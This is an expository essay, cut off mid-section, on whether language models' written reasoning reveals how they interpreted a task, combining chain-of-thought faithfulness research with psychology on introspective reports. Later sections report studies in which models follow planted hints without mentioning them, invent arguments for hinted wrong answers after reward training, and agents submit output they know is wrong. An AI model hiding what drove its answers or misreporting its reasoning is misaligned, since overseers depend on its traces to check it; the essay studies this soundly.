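# Using a Model's Stated Reasoning to Diagnose Misunderstood Tasks

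## Stated reasoning, faithfulness and task interpretation

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to generate text from very large amounts of existing text. People use these models to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks with many steps, and the models often write out reasons along with the result. When the result is wrong, those reasons may show that the model misunderstood what the task's author meant. But it is uncertain whether they can be relied on for this, because they can leave out or misstate what produced the answer.

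A rationale is any text in which a model states reasons for an answer or an action. A rationale that comes before the answer is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and one that comes after is called a post-hoc explanation. Only a trace can influence the answer, because a model generates each word based on the words before it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a trace. A user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimeters. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30. The evaluation organization METR, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), recommends thinking of a trace more as a scratchpad that helps the model through the task than as a narrative about its reasoning.

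Users do not always see the raw trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a provider's summary of it and from the explanation shown in an interface. A summary can drop hesitations and reversals, and it can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was in the raw trace. It may therefore omit the sentence that would have revealed a misread instruction.

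### Which problem, and by what computation

Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reflects the computation that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing a rationale is to people. A fluent, sensible paragraph can be highly plausible but wholly unfaithful. Barez and colleagues define a faithful rationale more exactly, as a correct but simplified causal model of the computation. It identifies the factors that mattered to the answer and how they fit together, but need not list every internal operation. If negating a step doesn't change the model's answer, that step was irrelevant. A rationale is also unfaithful if it omits something that drove the answer, such as a hint in the prompt.

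*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some researchers also call an output faithful when it sticks to what the user supplied. A model that misreads its instructions is unfaithful in this sense, even if its rationale accurately describes the misreading and is therefore faithful in the sense that matters for diagnosis.

Doubts about the faithfulness of reasoning traces date from experiments in 2023. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues found models following a hint without mentioning it, and that Lanham and colleagues altered traces and found signs that the traces might not reflect the model's reasoning. Researchers still rely on traces despite these doubts. Barez and colleagues estimate that 18.6% of a sample of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 build a method on the trace as an account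 of internal computation, for instance by reading it to diagnose errors.

A model's stated reasoning can be evidence of which problem it solved or of how it computed the answer, and it can be right about the first but wrong about the second. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. Researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path in the network approximated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When a user asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This explanation misdescribes the computation but correctly identifies the problem as adding the two numbers. Anyone who used it to predict the model's answer to 47 plus 38 would expect 85, regardless of how the network computes the sum.

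Cognitive scientists have a standard vocabulary for this separation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis for information-processing systems to language models. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level concerns their physical realization. Different algorithms can solve the same problem. Ku and colleagues mostly take the problem a language model solves to be predicting the next word, which is what it is trained to do. Diagnosing a misunderstood task requires identifying the narrower problem that the model solved in response to a particular prompt.

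An observer can check which problem a model is solving without checking whether its stated reasoning matches its internal computation. A reading of a task assigns a right answer to every possible input. Two readings that differ in substance assign different answers to at least some inputs, so the observer can supply those inputs and see which answers the model gives. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that many supposed tests of faithfulness only compare a model's outputs with one another, and so measure self-consistency rather than the inner process. This is a serious objection when the claim is about computation. But outputs are the right evidence for which problem the model is solving, because that claim is about outputs.

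The separation is not perfect, because a model's way of computing affects where it makes mistakes. Ku and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. "Count the letters" correctly describes the task the model was attempting, but it predicts the answer badly for lists of 29, because an interpretation of the task predicts outputs only to the extent that the model can carry it out.

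### The absent student

Suppose a teacher gives a model the results 80, 70, 75 and one absence, and asks for the average with absences excluded. The right answer is 225 divided by 3, or 75. The model writes that an absence counts as zero, divides 225 by 4 and answers 56.25.

The stated interpretation is the reading of the task that a rationale expresses; here, that absences count as zero. The acted-on interpretation is the reading that best predicts what the model does across variants of the task. A single answer cannot establish it, because several readings can produce the same number. A model that always divided by four, perhaps because it took the course to have four tests, would also answer 56.25. Other lists separate the candidates:

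| Results | Absences excluded | Absences count as zero | Total always divided by four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 70, 75, absent | 75 | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| 90, 60, absent | 75 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 80, 70, 75, absent, absent | 75 | 45 | 56.25 |
| 80, 70, 75 | 75 | 75 | 56.25 |

In general, if a student has *n* scores that add up to *S*, and *k* absences, the average is *S*/*n* when absences are excluded and *S*/(*n* + *k*) when they count as zero. The two formulas agree when there are no absences or when every score is zero, so such lists can't show which reading the model used. If the model answers 50, 45 and 75 on the last three lists, its stated interpretation matches its acted-on interpretation, and the teacher has found a misunderstanding, meaning an acted-on interpretation that differs from what the task's author intended.

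None of this depends on how the model adds. It might sum from left to right, use parallel paths like those in the Anthropic example, or write a short program. It might add a zero for each absence, or leave absences out of the sum but count them in the divisor. These last two procedures give the same answer for every list, so they differ only in computation.

In a variant of this case, the rationale contains the correct interpretation, "the absence is excluded", but the answer is still 56.25, which is wrong. The model may consistently count absences in the divisor, which would mean it is acting on the zero reading despite what it wrote. Or it may have dropped the absence correctly and then miscounted the remaining scores this one time. The word "excluded" may also be ambiguous, since a model could leave the absence out of the total, keep it in the divisor, and describe that as exclusion. Testing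 more lists would show whether the error is regular, and asking for "the average of the tests the student sat" would show whether the original wording was at fault.

Mismatches of this general kind occur. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, manually classified 583 wrong answers that Meta's openly available Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave to competition-style mathematics problems. In 37 of them, the model had derived the correct conclusion but gave a different value as its final answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) shows that models can also reach right answers through traces that fail a formal check, even on simple synthetic arithmetic problems, but cautions that an invalid trace does not prove that no useful reasoning took place internally. A mismatch between rationale and answer is therefore a reason to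 investigate, but it does not by itself show which of the two reflects the model's reading of the task.

### Other causes of a wrong answer

Misunderstanding the task is one of several possible causes of a wrong answer, and it is hard to tell the cause from the number alone. The easiest alternative to describe is a calculation slip, which *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) defines as faulty arithmetic or algebra "despite an otherwise correct setup". For example, a model makes a slip if it excludes the absence but adds 80, 70 and 75 to get 215, and so answers 71.67. Slips tend to be less consistent across lists than misreadings, although the letter-counting result is a warning that slips can have a pattern too. Some errors are hard to classify as one or the other. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 incorrect traces from a task in which models had to count items in a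 prompt. In the largest group, the model wrote the list out again and reported where its own copy stopped. Such a model may have understood that it should count the list, but then measured the wrong thing.

A model can also fail because it lacks knowledge. If the teacher asks for a geometric mean and the model misremembers the formula, it has identified the right quantity but can't calculate it. This seems to be fairly rare in school mathematics. Yoshida and colleagues assigned 32 errors to faulty mathematical knowledge, against 185 to problem understanding, 135 to calculation and algebra, and 230 to logic, with some problems in more than one class. In one of their examples, a collection of "at least 200" eggs leaves one egg over when packed in twelves or in thirteens. The model answered 157, which satisfies every condition except the minimum; the correct answer is 313. When the prompt included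 a reminder to check that it had extracted every condition, the model answered 313, which suggests that it had missed the condition rather than lacked the mathematics. However, the researchers classified written solutions, so their counts describe the errors on the page and don't establish that the model would drop a minimum from other problems.

Sometimes the instruction is at fault. If the teacher had asked for the student's average without mentioning absences, 75 and 56.25 would both be defensible. A model that gave the unwanted answer would still have misunderstood by the bare definition, but the wording allowed its reading and should be fixed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how common this is. It covers 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected or objected to a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands on their behalf.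 In 27% of the episodes the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those misreadings the developer had left something important out of the request. One agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages.

The hardest alternative to rule out is that the model understood the instruction but disregarded it. A model might note that absences are to be excluded and then count them as zero anyway, reasoning that a missed test should count against the student. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents ask for help when they need it, describes both kinds of failure, misunderstanding and disregard. In one case, GPT 5.4 had to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind, with no sign that it registered the change. In others, an agent had explicit evidence that its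 output was wrong and submitted it anyway. Clearer wording might help in the badge case, but it would not help an agent that already had the evidence.

Researchers often cannot tell from logs which cause was at work. Tang and colleagues attributed 36% of their episodes to the model not following an instruction it had clearly received, but they used that label only when no more specific cause explained the case, and it may well include misreadings that left no trace in the conversation. They could not determine a cause in another 27%. When two researchers independently labeled the same 100 episodes, they agreed on the cause 65% of the time.

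### Readings made up to fit the answer

A skeptic can accept all these distinctions and still doubt that the stated interpretation is informative. The model may have reached 56.25 without relying on any view about absences, then written "an absence counts as zero" because that would justify the answer. Psychologists have raised much the same objection to people's reports of their own thinking. Anthropic found direct evidence that this can happen in models. When Claude received a hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards and produced intermediate steps that led to the hinted value.

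*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds to the worry by testing when a model reaches its answer. The experiments cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed during the reasoning in only 32% of queries, averaged over multiple-choice, numerical, search and tool-selection tasks. In the rest, the answer was in place before the first sentence of the trace, so no reading stated later could have produced it. The stated reading may be invented in these cases, but it may also be accurate. A model could settle on counting absences as zero while it processes the prompt, arrive at 56.25, and only then write down the reading it used.

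To test whether a model used the reading it states or invented it afterward, an investigator can write down what that reading predicts for new lists, chosen so that rival readings give different numbers. The investigator then collects the model's answers without asking for reasons, so that no new rationale can influence them. The original answer doesn't count as evidence, because an invented reading would be made to fit it. A reading invented to justify 56.25 has no particular tendency to predict 50 for the second list in the table and 45 for the third.

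The prediction should also beat what an observer could have guessed from the wrong answer alone. Anyone who sees 56.25 can work out that it is 225 divided by 4, and may suspect the zero reading without seeing the rationale. But the same number would result whether the model counts absences as zero or always divides by four. If the rationale names the zero reading and the new answers fit it, and if such matches occur across many tasks more often than guessing would explain, then rationales contain information about the interpretation the model acted on that the wrong answers alone do not. Repeated runs provide another check, because if the stated reading changes each time while the answers keep following one rule, the readings are probably made up.

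Success on these tests would not show whether the sentence about absences helped cause the answer or whether both came from an earlier step inside the network. The teacher does not need to settle this question of faithfulness to learn why the averages are wrong and what the model will do with the next student's results.

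## What psychology found about people's reports of their own thinking

Psychologists studied the accuracy of people's explanations of their own thinking long before anyone asked the same question about language models. In psychology, a verbal report is what a person says about their own thinking, during a task or after it. A report can lack accuracy, or veridicality, through omission, when the person leaves out something that happened, or through commission, when they describe something that did not happen. How often reports are inaccurate depends heavily on whether people are reporting what they had in mind or what caused their response.

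### Reasons that people infer

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. People usually can't say how they recalled their mother's maiden name, yet they readily explain why they took a job or like an acquaintance. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know where such explanations come from and whether they are right.

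In one experiment, 81 male psychology students memorized a list of word pairs, some of which the researchers had chosen to influence a later word-association task. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, should make a student more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, eight such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The researchers then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all could still recall nearly all of the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. When the researchers suggested that the pairs had influenced them, about a third agreed that this was probable, but their reports didn't match the actual effects. For some answers no students reported an influence, and for others the number who did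 was up to 2.4 times the number the pairs had probably influenced.

Some of the students who mentioned the box may have been right. Since 10% gave the expected answer without having learned the pair, about half of the 20% would presumably have given it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that other causes may often have mattered more than the one they manipulated. In 1978, Smith and Miller made the related objection that an effect measured across groups can't establish what any particular person could or could not access (recounted in Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*).

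Nisbett and Wilson got a cleaner result when they laid out four identical pairs of stockings, in what looked like a consumer survey, and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewers suggested it. Because the pairs were identical, no difference in knit or sheerness could have been the real reason.

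People also reported influences that did not exist. In another experiment, 152 students read an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the excerpt, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

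Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who give reasons for their behavior are often judging which causes would be plausible, rather than consulting any memory of the process. They base these judgments on theories about behavior that are common in their culture. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may only have considered why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that no one they strongly disliked was there. Such theories are often correct, so reports based on them are often correct too.

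If this is right, an outsider who knows the situation only from a description should give much the same reports as the people who were in it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counselor. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants made four judgments about her and then said how each fact had influenced each judgment. Observers who never saw the file said how such facts would influence their own judgments. The researchers measured each fact's real effect by comparing participants who had received it with those who had not. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

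| Judgment of the applicant | Participants' reports and real effects | Participants' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| How much they liked her | −.31 | .89 |

Participants knew what had influenced their judgments of intelligence but had almost no idea what had influenced their other judgments, and the observers agreed with them throughout. On intelligence, the observers' predictions correlated .98 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than what an observer can work out from a general description. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argued that the comparison with observers was confounded and that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively. Agreement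 is ambiguous, since a person who remembers a cause will say the same thing as an observer who guesses it correctly. But the test is a good way to decide whether a report is worth collecting, because a report that an outsider could have written adds nothing to a diagnosis, even if it is true.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they currently sense, and what they plan or intend, and know these things better than an observer does. They also expected accurate reports where a culture has explicit rules, as when a card player says they played a trump because they had no cards in the suit that was led.

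### What passes through short-term memory

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accepted most of these findings but explained them with a theory of how people produce reports. According to this theory, the information a person is attending to sits in short-term memory, which holds only about four familiar items. Long-term memory holds far more, but people must retrieve its contents into short-term memory before reporting them. So people can report what they are attending to and some of what they attended to earlier, and anything else they say about their thinking is an inference.

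Someone who multiplies 45 by 17 in their head holds the 45, the 7, a carried 3 and the intermediate product 315 in short-term memory at various points, and can say each of these aloud. They can't report how they know that 3 plus 4 is 7, because that answer comes from long-term memory in a single step and only the result reaches their attention. Practice turns more of a task into steps of this kind, so an expert may be able to report less than a beginner.

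Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalization by how much a person must do to turn a thought into speech. At Level 1 the thought is already in words, and the person simply says it. At Level 2 they have to put it into words first, for example when they describe the arrangement of tiles in a sliding puzzle. This can slow them down, and they may leave some things out, but it shouldn't change the course of their thinking. At Level 3 they have to do something more, such as report only certain thoughts, like the hazards they notice while driving, or explain their thinking. Ericsson and Simon expected this extra work to change the thinking.

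Timing also matters. A concurrent report, which a person gives while working, draws on what is in short-term memory at that moment. If the task was short and the question follows at once, some of that content is still there for a retrospective report. Otherwise the person has to retrieve it, and may recall nothing or something similar but wrong. Ericsson and Simon were especially wary of general questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" after a long series of trials. A person might answer from memory, redo one of the tasks and describe that, or rely on what they know about how such tasks should be done, and a researcher can't tell which from the answer alone.

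People who are asked for their reasons often never had them in short-term memory. Someone working on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, may make a move without formulating any reason for it, and then has to construct one if an experimenter insists. In an experiment by Gagné and Smith, people who had to state a reason for every move found shorter solutions than people who did not, presumably because the requirement made them plan. Psychologists use the term "reactivity" for a change in behavior caused by asking for a report. A later meta-analysis of 94 studies, which Šekrst and Geld cite, associated reactivity with requests to describe or explain, but found that simply thinking aloud had no average effect on accuracy.

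The two kinds of report also read differently. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) gives the example of someone who multiplies 24 by 36 aloud and says "carry the 2", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty", without trying to make sense to anyone. When people explain their thinking to a listener, they fill in gaps, correct themselves and may even switch to a more orderly method because it is easier to describe. Their explanation is easier to follow, but it may be a poorer record of how they would have thought if left alone.

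This theory makes sense of many of Nisbett and Wilson's results. People can only theorize when they are asked a question that they can't answer from memory. In one study they discuss, an interviewer told volunteers that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why. The volunteers couldn't remember the answer, because they had not compared themselves with the other volunteers at the time. Similarly, readers of an excerpt from *Rabbit, Run* couldn't remember how it would have felt with a passage that their version lacked.

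A 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier is harder to interpret. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint afterward. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention it. The people who didn't mention it said the idea had come all at once, so there may have been no intermediate step to remember. But Maier also gave some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before he set the cord swinging. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. They had attended to the twirling weight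 and could report it correctly, but they were wrong about its effect.

### Reports as data

Ericsson and Simon's most useful idea for reading a model's rationales is to treat a verbal report as data, like a response time or an eye movement. This idea doesn't depend on the details of short-term memory. A researcher who records an eye movement looks for a theory, rather than asking whether to believe it, and the theory has to explain the eye movement along with everything else the person did. Likewise, a statement can be informative even if it's false, and it has no special authority as a direct view of the mind.

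On this approach, a report supports a diagnosis to the extent that the report would be hard to explain if the diagnosis were wrong. Suppose a researcher asks someone whether they used subgoals to solve a problem, and they say yes. They may have used subgoals, or they may have guessed that the researcher wanted that answer. If they instead mention, without prompting, that they were first trying to reach a particular position, and their moves were heading there, the remark is hard to explain unless they had that subgoal. The same applies to the model that averaged a student's grades. If it writes that it followed the instructions carefully, that is almost no evidence of how it treated the absence, because it could easily write that however it had interpreted them. "An absence counts as zero" is much better evidence, because it implies particular answers for other students.

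The closest human research to this case concerns people who state a rule and then apply it. In Verplanck and Oskamp's experiment, participants sorted illustrated cards into two piles and said which rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people placed 71.8% of the cards correctly but stated a correct rule, or one correlated with it, on only 48.4% of trials. Dulany and O'Connell showed that guessing could explain this gap, which had looked like evidence that people's sorting didn't match their stated rules. Someone who doesn't know the rule will still pick the right pile half the time. If people know the answer on a proportion *p* of trials, they should be right on *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 of them. Setting this equal to 71.8% gives *p* = 43.6%, which is close to the 48.4% of trials on which they stated a correct or correlated rule.

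When the experimenters rewarded correct rules instead, people stated one on 92.8% of trials but sorted only 76.8% of the cards correctly. They misplaced cards because the wording of the rules was ambiguous for the pictures on them, and newcomers who were given the correct rule misplaced the same proportion. In their own replication, Dulany and O'Connell checked each card against the rule the person had just stated, and the placement matched the rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. So a person can state the right rule, follow it as they understand it and still give wrong answers. Similarly, a model might write that it "excluded" an absence that it left in the divisor.

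Consistency of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks. People who have just announced a rule may sort the next card to match it. Ericsson and Simon also cite an experiment in which people explained each placement, and their reasons fit on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But a reason that someone makes up after placing a card will nearly always fit it. A study by Frankel, Levine and Karpf is more persuasive, because people described the basis of a whole run of responses made without feedback, and their descriptions fit more than 90% of those responses.

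Even an honest statement of a rule can be incomplete. In another experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people learned a concept, wrote down their rule for it and sorted a set of test items. A week later they sorted the items again from their written rule, and strangers sorted them from the same text. All the sortings were broadly similar, but the learners' second sortings were closer to the strangers' than to their own first ones, so the learners had evidently known something at first that they hadn't written down. Ericsson and Simon think such an omission makes some information unavailable but doesn't discredit the rest. They quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who said a protocol is relatively reliable "only for what it positively contains". Maier's useless hint shows that even what a protocol contains can be unreliable when it is a claim about causes.

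### Swapped faces and weighted choices

In 2005 Johansson and colleagues reported an effect they called choice blindness. Participants looked at two photographs of women's faces, chose the one they found more attractive, received the photograph and explained their choice. On 3 of 15 trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of these swaps went undetected at the time, and some participants justified their choice with features that only the swapped-in face had, which can't have been their reasons for choosing the other face.

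The false explanations were also hard to tell from the genuine ones. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) presented choice blindness as a way to follow up on Nisbett and Wilson's work. Šekrst and Geld report that the 2006 paper's analysis of participants' wording found relatively few systematic differences between explanations of real and swapped choices. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, comparisons of certainty, specificity, emotionality and complexity found no significant difference. An explanation is therefore no more likely to be true because it is detailed and confident.

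Choice blindness does not prove that people make up their reasons from nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from pupil size and behavior that people covertly detect swaps. Šekrst and Geld also describe a 2021 study by Rebouillat and colleagues, who found that people's reports drew on both internal evidence about their decision and external feedback, and that misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. For example, someone who only slightly preferred one face has little internal evidence to weigh against the swapped photograph they are handed.

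The strongest recent evidence in favor of self-reports comes from choices in which people weigh several attributes. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between pairs of options, such as homes to rent, that differed on nine attributes. They then asked participants how much weight they had given each attribute, and compared these reports with the weights estimated from the choices. Participants' correlations averaged .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in a study of movies. Many participants had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still .75, .82 and .52.

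Morris and colleagues think that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s underestimated people's self-knowledge because they assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes. Only 40% of participants in the new studies did so, and the rest took shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute. Morris and colleagues also ran a demanding version of Nisbett and Wilson's observer test. Observers saw all of another person's choices and could earn money by working out the weights, but they were less accurate than the person who had made the choices. This result is hard to explain if people only apply a shared theory or infer their preferences from their own behavior.

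Participants were worse at reporting how they had turned the weights into a choice. On a standardized scale, the relationship between the shortcuts people reported and those they probably used was .22 to .27, compared with .52 to .74 for the weights. Shortcuts may be harder to estimate from choices, but people may also know which considerations mattered to them better than they know how they combined them.

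These results are consistent with the stocking experiment, because Morris and colleagues asked only about attributes that were visible features of the options and respectable reasons for choosing. The position of a pair of stockings is neither. Even when attributes are visible, people's reports can be inaccurate. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024) examined how parents choose between schools, and found average correlations of only about .40 between the weights behind their choices and their ratings of each attribute's importance. In one of its studies, parents' stated weights would have led to a different school in 16% of choices.

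### From people to models

An interpretation of a task is more like a card-sorting rule or the attributes of a home than the position of a pair of stockings. A person could hold "An absence counts as zero" in mind, put it into words and apply it to the next student. If models resemble people in this respect, a teacher should expect a better answer to "How did you treat the absence?" than to "Why did you read the instruction that way?" The second question is about a cause, and a model can answer it with any plausible theory about ambiguous instructions.

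Even people, though, may interpret an instruction without noticing that they have done so. Ericsson and Simon held that people recognize familiar words and patterns directly, and that only the result reaches short-term memory. Someone who takes an ambiguous instruction in one sense may never notice the other, and so has no decision to report. A model may likewise divide by four in its rationale without mentioning absences. That omission wouldn't show that the model hadn't interpreted the instruction.

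A reasoning trace also differs from thinking aloud in its role. Ericsson and Simon wanted speech that didn't change the thinking, but a model's trace can influence the answer that follows, as a calculation on paper does. The stated reading may then fit the answer because the model wrote it down first, and the same model might act on another reading if it had to answer immediately. In other cases, as Datta and colleagues found with a small model, the answer is fixed before the trace begins. The trace could then have been composed to suit that answer, like the explanations of the swapped faces, even though it appears before the answer and so looks like a concurrent report.

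Training affects how a rationale sounds. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, compared a model's writing with 630 remarks that 10 students made while thinking aloud about chemistry problems. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the next remark, then measured how similar in meaning each remark was to what came before it. The model's remarks followed on much more closely than the students' did, and the gap doubled, from .22 to .44 on the similarity scale, when the model also received the problem statement and the tutor's feedback. The model's remarks were also longer. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model produced a step-by-step solution to the whole problem. A smaller open model behaved similarly.

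Borchers and colleagues suggest that models learn from polished expert solutions and lack the working-memory limits that break up human speech. Their experiment tested how a model imitates a student, so it doesn't show that a model's own traces misdescribe its reasoning. But the experiment does give a reason to interpret tidy writing differently in models. When a person thinks aloud in tidy paragraphs, a psychologist may suspect that they have started explaining themselves to a listener. Tidy paragraphs from a model don't support that suspicion, because it writes that way even when told to sound like a struggling beginner. For the same reason, a lack of hesitation is poor evidence that the model found an instruction clear.

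Training can also make a model's reports more accurate. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, adapted the attribute-weight experiments to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. They trained the models further on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary agents, such as a Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each agent had random weights for five attributes, and the training examples never stated these weights. The researchers used the models' later choices to estimate the weights they had learned. They asked the models to report the weights in separate conversations, so that the models couldn't look back at their choices. The reports correlated with the learned weights at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to .74 and .75, even for agents that the examples had not covered.

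Plunkett and colleagues also asked the original models, which had not learned the new preferences, the same questions. Those models' reports correlated with the learned weights at only .10 and −.01, so general knowledge about what people want in a condo can't explain the trained models' accuracy. Unlike the observers in Morris and colleagues' experiment, however, the original models never saw the choices. A separate model that read them might have inferred the weights just as well as the trained models reported them. The experiment also concerns stable preferences that the researchers instilled through many examples, whereas a model that misunderstands a task has usually formed its interpretation from a single prompt.

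The largest gap in the analogy is short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon could predict which reports to trust because they had a theory of what people can report, namely the contents of a small store that also guides the next step of their thinking. Nothing in the design of a language model guarantees such a store. The model can use both the prompt and the trace as it writes, but a sentence in either may have no effect on the answer. The network can also use information that never appears in the text, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added two numbers. It then described carrying the 1, which is what Nisbett and Wilson would have expected from a person who had no access to the process but knew how schools teach addition. Without a theory of what models can report, researchers have to measure how often models' stated readings of a task match their behavior, and a good result on one kind of task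 may not hold for another.

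## How model rationales omit or invent an interpretation

Researchers have often measured unfaithful rationales, but rarely with task interpretation in mind. In the most common experiment, they plant a cause in the prompt and check whether the rationale mentions it. If it doesn't, the rationale has failed by omission, as people's reports did when they left out the position of the stockings. An omission usually leaves someone diagnosing a misunderstanding without a useful clue. An invented interpretation can do more harm, because the investigator may rewrite the wrong part of the instruction. Some rationales also fail to support their own answers, which makes it unclear whether a misreading stated in the rationale affected the answer.

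### Hints that go unmentioned

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the planted-hint experiment to 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, whose hints included a pattern in the positions of the answers to worked examples. Newer versions mostly use explicit hints. In Young's version, a model answers a multiple-choice question first without a hint and then with one that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, Young counts the hint as an influence, and another model judges whether the reasoning trace acknowledges it. Young then calculates the percentage of influenced answers whose traces acknowledge the hint. Some of the changes may be unrelated to the hint, since a model that is undecided between B and C might switch by chance.

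Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that two models that write long traces usually didn't mention hints that had affected their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For more troubling hints, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

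In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. In one example, a model has to choose which of four things increases cancer risk, and the hint points to fish. The model writes a long explanation of why fish is the right answer and never mentions the hint.

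An investigator who read that explanation would probably conclude that the model understood the question but had a false belief about fish. But after such training, the model is interpreting the task as "choose the option the hint points to", and nothing in the trace shows this. The investigator could discover it by moving the hint to another option and checking whether the model's answer moves with it.

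In ordinary prompts, an unmentioned hint is often less serious for diagnosing misunderstandings. A model may give too much weight to a professor's opinion but still interpret the question correctly. Its trace then states the right interpretation but omits a cause of the answer. The 25% and 39% figures therefore don't estimate how often models state their interpretation of a task.

The rates also vary widely between models. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and the hints influenced 10,276 answers. Overall, 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for it. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader criterion for acknowledgment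 and possible updates to the model.

The criterion alone can change the measured rate of acknowledgment. For hints from a professor, one of Young's methods accepted any matching phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of models. It found acknowledgment in 97.3% of traces. A stricter judge, which checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, found it in 53.9%. Many traces evidently mention the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. Such a mention may not be a faithful account, but it is enough for an investigator to know what to test.

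A reasoning trace may mention a hint that the final answer omits, so investigators' findings depend on which they read. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but it could also arise because final answers are short texts written for the user and omit most of the model's working.

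### Incomplete or unfaithful?

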